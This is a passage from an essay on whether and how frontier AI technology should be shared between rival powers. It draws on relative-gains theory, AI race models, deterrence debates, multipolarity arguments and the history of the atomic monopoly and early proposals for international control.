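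Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in Grieco's account. One is that Grieco wrote that a state will refuse whenever its partner gains more, but his formula does not imply this. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and its sensitivity to the gap, k, is 0.7, then its utility, U, is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. Because U is positive, the state accepts. The formula seems more sensible than Grieco's written claim, because governments do sign unequal deals.

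The more important fault is that Grieco compares a deal with zero, when a state should compare it with what it would face without the deal. Lieshout points out that a state will accept an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. This matters for AI because the alternative to an agreement may be a dangerous race.

### When the gap matters less

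Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but showed that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. In the research programme example, the first state might gain 10 and its partner 14, while a third state outside the programme gains nothing. The first state falls 4 behind its partner but moves 10 ahead of the outsider. If it cares equally about both, its relative position has improved on average, and a higher k makes the deal more attractive. If it refuses, the partner might offer the same programme to the outsider, leaving the first state behind both.

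The example depends on the first state caring equally about its partner and the outsider. If it puts 90% of its concern on its partner and 10% on the outsider, the average gap is 2.6 against it, and it refuses once k passes about 3.8, which is not much higher than 2.5. Grieco raised a similar objection in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), complaining that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the disputed assumptions.

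Snidal's result is encouraging for sharing among many middling powers, but less so for frontier AI, where two states are far ahead and concerned mainly with each other. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains can still shape cooperation when a few states dominate.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell models states that care only about their own welfare and do not dislike a rival's success in itself. But a rival that gains more from trade may later be able to use force. If war would do little enough damage to be a realistic option, a small disadvantage now can lead to a large loss later, so the state refuses the unequal deal. If war would be ruinous for both, the rival cannot make much use of its extra gain, and cooperation becomes possible again. In Grieco's terms, k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends on whether those gains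 can be turned into force.

Powell's account is the most useful of the three for deciding what to share, because it helps distinguish models that a rival's army could use, such as one that finds security flaws, from those it could hardly use, such as a crop-disease model.

Nuclear weapons should also make the United States and China less worried about each other's ordinary economic gains, because war between them would be ruinous for both. The worry returns if AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, for instance by disabling the other side's nuclear forces.

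### A model of racing, and the trouble with knowing the score

A rival that is denied a technology can still develop it, and the two powers may then race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

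The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a team that wins with safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team then weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of disaster. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, the two balance when safety equals μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) grows, and rises as skill matters more relative to risk-taking (μ).

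Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1 and μ of 2, the formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, so a narrow lead leaves very little safety.

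Making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, but that is hardly possible in AI, where companies publish benchmark scores within hours of a release.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity, but under their formula sharing could also make the race less safe. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, which gives it a safety level of 0.5. If it shares enough technology to cut its lead to 0.1 and enmity stays the same, its safety falls to 0.1. Enmity would have to drop to 0.2 to keep safety at 0.5. Sharing capabilities therefore makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it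 reduces the lead. Sharing safety methods would avoid this problem, provided they made precautions easier to take without helping anyone go faster.

The teams in the model make one choice and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race in equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing its plan alone. When the risk is high, both slow to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

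Information has the opposite effect here. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's position encourages competitors to take risks if they can only speed up, but it supports restraint if each can hold back for as long as the other does. Governments that want to share information about their progress would therefore do better to agree first on how they will use it.

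There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or when their opponent had just done so, and less likely when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis of a simplified game, so they are weak evidence of how a government would act. But they suggest that the greater risk comes from a state that believes it is falling behind.

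### Is restraint rational for each state?

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their conclusion is more optimistic than the race model's. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-off game in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but both states end up sabotaging each other.

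The disagreement is about how each state ranks four outcomes: both show restraint, both race, it races alone, or the other state races alone. To illustrate how much the ranking depends on the risk of disaster, suppose mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state. A state that races alone wins a prize of 10, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 5 on average. A disaster costs both states 20 and wipes out the prize, and it is one and a half times as likely when both race as when only one does.

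| Risk of disaster if one races / if both race | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 1.25 |
| 20% / 30% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 40% / 60% | 6 | −2 | −8 | −10 |

At 10%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Martin and Kelly's conclusion fails here unless something else changes. At 20%, each state does best by matching the other's choice. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think it describes AI competition better than a race does. At 40%, a state should hold back even if its rival doesn't. The pattern is much the same as Fudenberg and Koh's.

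With these numbers, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk from a lone racer passes about 13%. If a disaster costs 100 instead of 20, the threshold drops to about 4%. Governments should arguably use the larger figure, because a disaster would kill their citizens as well as wipe out their companies' profits. A larger prize raises the threshold. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even at a high risk of ruin, since everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize. With a prize of 40 and a disaster cost of 20, a state would indeed race alone at a 50% risk. But the commentary goes too far in calling it rational to ignore the risk, because the racer would suffer the disaster too and should count whatever danger its own racing adds.

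*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A state that expects this should compare mutual restraint with a mutual race, and mutual restraint is much better on every point of comparison. The argument holds only if the opponent notices whether the state is racing. Wagman (2026) makes the same point about restraint in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that it is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back.

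Inspection could supply some of that confidence. In their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Even imperfect inspection helps deter cheating. In the 10% row, racing alone yields 7 and restraint yields 6. If the rival detects cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms, the cheater gets 1.25 instead of 7. Restraint then has the higher expected value once the chance of early detection exceeds about 17%. If detection comes late, the cheater keeps part of its lead, and the required chance is higher.

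Martin and Kelly are right that both states would be better off with mutual restraint on any of these numbers. Whether restraint is rational for each state depends on the risk, what the leaders believe about it, and how quickly each could catch the other cheating. A leader who puts the risk at 2% sees different payoffs from one who puts it at 30%, even in the same negotiation.

Relative gains make agreement harder still, because a pause may preserve the leader's advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If restraint is worth 8 to the United States and 4 to China, instead of 6 each, China values the deal at 4 − 4k by Grieco's formula. If the alternative is an even race at the 10% risk level, worth 1.25, China refuses once k passes about 0.7. At the 20% level the race is worth −2.5, and China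 accepts the unequal deal until k reaches about 1.6. China would also be more willing if its odds of winning the race were worse, or if it received a side payment, such as access to some of the technology.

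## The case for a multipolar technology order

China has its own reasons to refuse permanent second place. Some people argue that the rest of the world should also want several powers to hold frontier technology, because a monopoly would leave everyone else less safe and less free. They differ on how many powers should have it, and some of their arguments don't require a state to give its rival anything.

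### What a monopolist could do

The simplest reason to want a second holder of a powerful technology is that a state that alone held a powerful enough one could make everyone else obey it. This assumes that a technology can confer that much power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sets a high bar for a decisive strategic advantage, requiring that its holder get its way "across all levers of power" and be able to keep that position indefinitely. A system that could find and destroy every rival submarine and mobile missile launcher might qualify, because no rival could then retaliate, but a lead in chatbots would not.

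Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that a lead in AI can bring a decisive military advantage. On this view, AI will eventually take over the work of improving AI, and the pace of human researchers will no longer limit progress. Whoever reaches that point first will improve fastest, so even a small lead will grow. The leader can then design weapons and missile defences that its rivals cannot match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

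Sceptics doubt that the lead would last or be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Others expect spies to erase any lead. An earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, argues that an AI able to overwhelm rivals that have today's systems might not overwhelm a rival only slightly behind.

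The multipolar case for sharing depends largely on how big a lead allows one power to dominate. If China's lag of about three months is short enough to prevent domination, a balance already exists and the leader doesn't need to share anything. If three months is too long, the leader would have to share almost continuously, including systems it has not yet released. Under this argument, the leader would therefore have to share the most when it has the most to lose by sharing.

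A monopolist also might not use its power abroad. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union much more compliant either. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Stalin's policy was to build a bomb quickly and meanwhile show that threats would not move him. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

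But those four years are weak evidence about what a longer monopoly would have allowed. Holloway describes a Russian study which found that the roughly 1,000 bombs America had in 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, the American arsenal could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly could also endanger Americans by empowering dictators inside the United States.

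### The physicists who helped end the atomic monopoly

Two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, passed secrets to Moscow. In late 1944 Theodore Hall, who was 19, gave his old Harvard room-mate a description of implosion to take to a Soviet officer. Implosion sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team, handed over far more, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets copied that design for their first bomb, which they exploded in August 1949.

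The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* quotes Hall's 1997 statement that he worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression". He said he had meant only to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed. He also suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have used atomic weapons on China in 1949 or the early 1950s.

The Soviet officer's account, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, differs from the one Hall gave half a century later. In the officer's version, Hall says that no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a terrible thing. The officer had an incentive to make his recruit sound loyal, as Hall later did to sound even-handed, so it is hard to know whether the teenager wanted a balance of power or simply preferred one side.

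Fuchs did not claim to want a balance. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* includes an extract from his 1950 confession, in which he said that he first intended only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was going on, but agreed when they asked for more. He called passing on the principle of the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done". Money was not the motive, since he received only $280, according to Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor*. In the confession, as quoted by The New York Review of Books, he said he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did but still believed that it would "build a new world". The biologist Max Perutz, who had been interned with Fuchs in Canada, wrote in the London Review of Books in 1987 that Fuchs had talked in prison of helping the Russians "take over everything", which would have replaced one monopoly with another.

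Most estimates of the time the spies saved the Soviet Union are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs in November 1950, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from the time held by Papers Past. Perutz reports that Russian physicists gave the same range, and in 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the Western scientists who leaked secrets. Perutz distrusted such figures because German physicists had failed to build a working reactor after getting one measurement wrong, and without Fuchs the Russians might have lost many years in the same way.

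Holloway doesn't estimate how much time the spies saved. He thinks Soviet physicists were good enough to build a bomb without them, though more slowly, and he stresses that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. A Soviet team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which by one account saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That uranium may therefore have saved about as much time as the spies did by some estimates.

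On these figures, the American monopoly would probably have ended by 1951 anyway, but an extra year or two of it might still have mattered. Perutz mentions evidence that Stalin would not have encouraged North Korea to invade the South in 1950 without a bomb of his own. If so, breaking the monopoly made the Korean War more likely, even if it also reduced the risk of an American atomic attack.

The way the secrets reached Moscow also did harm. Fuchs's exposure influenced President Truman's order for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). His exposure also wrecked talks on continuing British-American atomic cooperation. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Western leaders to tell Moscow about the bomb openly, hoping this would prevent an arms race. Secret transfers gave the Soviet Union the technology without creating the trust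 that Bohr wanted.

### Deterrence, Waltz and Sagan

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. The best-known defence of that idea is Kenneth Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). Waltz, an American political scientist, argued that a weaker state can deter a stronger one without matching its arsenal. If there is even a small chance that a few warheads will survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities, the attacker has nothing to gain that is worth the risk. He expected new nuclear states to become cautious for the same reason that old ones did. He preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to either a rapid spread or none.

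The best evidence for Waltz's argument is that nuclear-armed states have never fought a full-scale war with each other. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but kept the fighting to a small mountainous area.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that military organisations control the weapons and make mistakes that no rational government would choose. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) collected examples from the American forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm went off at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway.

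Sagan added that officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do, and that new nuclear states may have little civilian control over their armed forces. Waltz answered that none of the accidents had led to war, because leaders who face destruction take care to stop in time. That record does not show that the risk is low, because even if the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would have about a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one.

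Sagan's argument carries over to AI better than Waltz's. Companies and armies can lose control of software at least as easily as they can mishandle bombs. Waltz's argument depends on deterrence, which requires each side to know roughly what the other can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two states might both believe they would win. A victim of a cyberattack may also not know whom to retaliate against. If AI does not threaten nuclear forces, those forces already provide deterrence, and spreading AI adds little.

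Waltz also did not want a multipolar world. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows its main rival and watches it closely, and neither depends so much on an ally that the ally can drag it into war, as happened to the great powers in 1914. Britain and France had nuclear weapons, but Waltz did not count them as poles because they were much weaker overall.

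Waltz favoured more nuclear powers but not more great powers. With AI, it might not be possible to have one without the other, because if AI comes to determine a country's economic and military strength, spreading it will create new great powers, which Waltz thought dangerous. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer took the opposite view of polarity in 1964, arguing that a state facing several potential rivals has less attention to spend on a quarrel with any one of them. The disagreement is hard to settle from history, because bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived together and either could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct war.

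### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A balance of power might also prevent war, because a state that expects its rival to become unbeatable may prefer to fight while it still can. Patell and Guest use the term "trampling" for what such a state fears, which is that a dominant rival would threaten its survival.

Suppose that a weaker state values an ordinary future at 40, being trampled at 0 and a strike now at 10. It does better to strike once it puts the chance of being trampled above 75%. If it could stop the rival's programme by sabotage, at a lower risk of nuclear retaliation, attacking might be worth 25, and the threshold would drop to 37.5%. Sharing enough technology to keep the weaker state competitive directly lowers its chance of being trampled, so it does not have to trust anyone's promises.

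Patell and Guest explain why promises, the obvious alternative, are hard to believe. An aggressive state would make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it was strong enough. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help, because the aggressive state would gladly spend it too. A government normally keeps its word partly because it will need other countries later, but a dominant state might not need them. Its leaders could also change, so even if China trusted the current American president, it would have to wonder about the next one.

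Patell and Guest also discuss AI systems that could not, or would not, help their owner dominate others. Nobody yet knows how to build these reliably or how to prove to a rival that no systems without these limits exist. Still, Patell and Guest think promises and safeguards could work together, because a rival may already doubt that decisive advantage is possible. In the example, the United States would only need to reduce the perceived risk below the threshold.

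There are good reasons to doubt that a government would strike. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not destroy a programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and think a visible, rapid jump in a rival's AI could lead a government to take similar risks. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

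Sharing can provoke a strike as well as prevent one. France supplied Iraq with the Osirak reactor, and Israel destroyed it in an air strike in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb. If the United States gave China advanced AI, India or Japan might feel threatened in the same way, though neither could easily attack China. As more countries catch up, there are more pairs of countries in which one may fear that the other will overtake it.

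The weaker state may not need to match the stronger one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in limits on their use, distinguishes between guaranteeing that AI will preserve the balance of power and guaranteeing that one state's AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Under the second guarantee, one country could pull far ahead in medicine or economic growth without giving anyone a reason to attack.

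### Different values, different mistakes

Even a benevolent power can be wrong. If one country's government decided what advanced AI may say, teach and research, its mistakes would spread everywhere, and no other country would be trying something different. If several countries made these decisions separately, people could compare the results and copy what works.

Soviet genetics is a good example. From 1948 Stalin's government enforced the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genes, and geneticists lost their jobs. Scientists in other countries kept studying genetics, so Soviet biologists had a working science to return to when Lysenko lost power in 1965. Economic historians such as Joel Mokyr make a similar argument about early modern Europe, where thinkers who angered one ruler could often publish or find shelter under another.

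This argument is strong when mistakes are survivable, but it fails when one mistake anywhere harms everyone. If each AI developer had an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the risk from five developers would be almost 10%. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers disagree about whether a system is safe and the least cautious one decides for all of them.

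Competition may also erode the supposedly valuable differences between states. Rendall and colleagues expect states that put power first to gain influence over states that don't. A country that wanted slow, heavily supervised AI might have to abandon that preference to keep up. Europe's many states produced new ideas but also fought each other for centuries.

The argument also applies to individuals, since a government can be independent without its citizens being so. If the Chinese and American governments each had their own AI but let citizens use only approved models, most people would have access to only one of the world's two sets of values.

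### Depending on somebody else's AI

Governments outside the United States and China worry most immediately that a foreign supplier could cut them off or make demands. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Almost everyone else rents access. A supplier can set conditions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, and the United Arab Emirates accepted terms of this kind in its partnership with the United States. Access can also stop, as it did when American models were cut off in June 2026.

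*AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that more countries will want control over their own AI. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides this control into data, compute, models and norms, and argues that a government that pursues it too hard will lose the foreign ideas and equipment that make its AI useful. A country that insisted on building everything itself could fall ten years behind others.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes firms selling "sovereign" clouds and language models to governments, and cites a warning that these products can hide continued dependence on American companies. For example, a data centre on French soil gives France some legal control over what happens there, but no way to replace the chips.

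Having several suppliers may be enough to protect a country from coercion. India could keep the Tarapur reactors running without enriching its own uranium, as long as it had a seller that Washington could not control. Likewise, a country that can switch between American and Chinese models, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, is much harder to coerce than one with a single contract. The sovereignty argument therefore supports competition among suppliers and some local computing capacity, but it does not show that every country needs to build frontier AI.

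### Who wants a multipolar order now

China's official foreign policy calls for an "equal and orderly multipolar world". Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative applies the idea to AI, opposing technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a global cooperation organisation, which became the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) a year later.

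Vladimir Putin has used both the coercion argument and the argument from values. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, that nobody should have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. In 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable, complaining that Western models ignored Russian culture. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, asked in a 2025 statement for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access.

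India stresses access more than rivalry. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said governance must ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, and that India was building a language model suited to its diversity.

Several American allies have similar worries. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies). France has worked with the United Arab Emirates and India on shared AI infrastructure. A guide for small states, presented at the United Nations in 2024, recommends coalitions that pool demand and talent. People often call such countries "middle powers", though *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have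 not agreed on a definition.

All of these governments would gain from the rule they recommend. One way to tell whether they support it on principle is to look at how they act when they hold the advantage. China dominates the processing of rare earths, which are essential for many magnets and electronics, and in 2023 it banned exports of key processing technology. China and Russia belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises them as nuclear powers and forbids most other countries to build nuclear weapons. Neither seems to believe that important technologies should always be held by many countries. They may reasonably reply that nuclear weapons are a special case, but that would not explain China's export ban.

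Putin's warning that a monopoly on advanced AI would be dangerous may be self-interested, but it could still be right. His motives matter more for predicting what will happen after a transfer. A country that wants only to catch up has no reason to help the next one once it has done so, and Russia can easily promise to share because it is so far behind.

### The case for keeping the lead in a few hands

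In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a coalition of democracies should stay ahead in AI by securing its supply chains, building quickly and denying adversaries key equipment such as advanced chips. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would have good reason to accept the same bargain. Amodei hopes that democracies could turn their lead into a lasting advantage, which he calls an "eternal 1991".

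The argument implies that who the powers are matters more than advocates of balance assume. A balance between governments does not protect the people living under them. A dictatorship with AI as good as anyone's can use it to watch and censor its own citizens, even if other states deter it from attacking them. Amodei is surely right that most people who value political freedom would prefer a world where free countries are stronger.

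But the strategy depends on the coalition remaining both democratic and ahead. Rendall and colleagues criticise a similar plan by Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would first secure a clear win and then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on AI. They point out that China might attack before the win was complete, or refuse the terms. The plan also relies on the United States making a generous offer once it no longer needs anyone's agreement. Amodei's company would profit from the coalition strategy, just as China would profit from multipolarity.

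A coalition of democracies could address some of these worries if its members could check each other. If Britain, Japan and Germany each had the means to run frontier AI without American permission, Washington could not easily turn the coalition's strength against them. The coalition would still be an American monopoly if they only rented American models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case for concentrating power that does not depend on democracies winning. He uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making authority, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that separate states cannot, such as arms races and other contests that everyone would prefer to avoid.

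Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why a singleton, a single authority over the whole world, might one day be necessary. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it, and 190 separate governments could not have prevented every attempt, because one careless government would have been enough to let an attack happen. If AI makes some equally destructive weapon easy to build, the world may need an authority that can act everywhere. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed something similar for atomic energy alone. But nobody could correct a singleton if it went wrong, and Bostrom warns that it could make tyranny permanent. A singleton will look more attractive to people who fear easily built weapons of mass destruction more than a government nobody can remove.

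In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives a more modest reason to prefer few powers. Barnett is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, and wants governments to keep the option of halting dangerous development. They would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and check each other's compliance. Barnett thinks the United States and China could build this system together and bring in their allies. This would be harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if more countries stopped following the United States or China.

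Barnett argues this point briefly and without data, but the logic is convincing. The number of relationships to monitor rises from one with two developers to ten with five. Snidal showed that relative gains matter less when many states take part, which makes trade deals easier. But a trade deal can go ahead without one reluctant state, whereas a single determined developer can defeat a pause.

Spreading the technology is also hard to reverse. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once several countries have the weights, monitoring large data centres will no longer be enough to enforce a pause. Advocates of multipolarity can answer that a pause run by two dominant powers would give other countries no say in when it ended. That lack of a say is a reason to give those countries a vote and inspectors, which they could have without the weights.

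### Two giants are not many powers

Most proposals for sharing between rivals concern the United States and China. If they shared everything with each other, neither could dominate the other through AI, and neither would have to fear that the other was about to pull ahead. That would be enough for the arguments from coercion and pre-emption, and Waltz would have thought two the best number of great powers, but the resulting order would be bipolar rather than multipolar.

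Other countries might gain from having two rival suppliers, as India did with reactor fuel, as long as the two kept competing. But powers that share technology may also start to share an interest in keeping others out. In 1967, despite the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to sign the treaty, complaining that it divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

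No third country is close to matching the United States or China in AI. All other countries combined have about a ninth as much frontier computing power as those two together. Open-weight models let a country with some chips run a system that is a few months old, which is useful protection against a cut-off, but they do not enable it to train the next one. An American transfer of technology to China would not help other countries catch up. A multipolar order would require both powers to help countries that neither now has much reason to fear.

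## Atomic energy: offers of international control and what civilian sharing led to

In 1946 the United States offered to share atomic technology, which it alone possessed, with its rival, the Soviet Union. It proposed to put its atomic plants under an international authority and eventually to dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Governments later shared civilian atomic technology widely, and a few recipients used that help to build weapons.

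### A secret with only a few years left

Niels Bohr learned of the bomb project from the British after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) published the case he had made to President Roosevelt in July 1944. He thought that any lead would be temporary and that a secret arms race would follow. To prevent one, countries would have to open their laboratories, factories and military preparations to each other, which no government would do without a guarantee of security in return. Bohr wanted the side in the lead to approach the others first, and to do so early. It could begin without revealing anything technical, by asking what the others would do if physics produced such a weapon. In March 1945 he warned that the same offer would look like coercion if it was made once the weapon was well advanced.

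Roosevelt and Churchill decided against Bohr in September 1944. According to the note of their conversation, enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, they rejected telling the world about the project as a step toward international control and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. Stalin already knew of the project from Fuchs and other spies, so the secrecy hid little from him, and he could see that his allies were withholding it.

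In *The Franck Report*, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Russian physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power since 1940. The scientists thought buying up the world's uranium wouldn't help, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely have some of its own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

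Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They doubted that anyone would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret, used it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. But if agreement looked unlikely, they thought the United States should put off even a demonstration, because proof that the bomb worked would start the arms race. So the fact that the secret would not last long was a reason for openness only if openness had a fair chance of leading to an agreement.

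Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took longer to reach this view. In July 1945 he thought that sharing might have to wait until Russia gave its citizens real liberties. In September, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dropped that condition because he expected the Soviets to resent it, and proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, with British support. All three countries would stop work on bombs, the United States would lock up the ones it had, and none of the three would use one unless they all agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. Stimson admitted that Russia might get the bomb a little sooner, but he thought Russia's willingness to cooperate once it had the bomb mattered more than whether it took four years or twenty to get it. He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy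 is to trust him", which is doubtful as a general rule and was a large risk to take with Stalin.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, preferred to negotiate through the United Nations. Stimson had warned against this because he thought the Soviets would not take a conference full of small countries seriously. Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, liked Bush's plan, partly because it put off substantive dealings with the Soviets, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime, but the two sides never agreed on an answer.

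### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy, chaired a committee to work out the American position, and it hired five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The consultants included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

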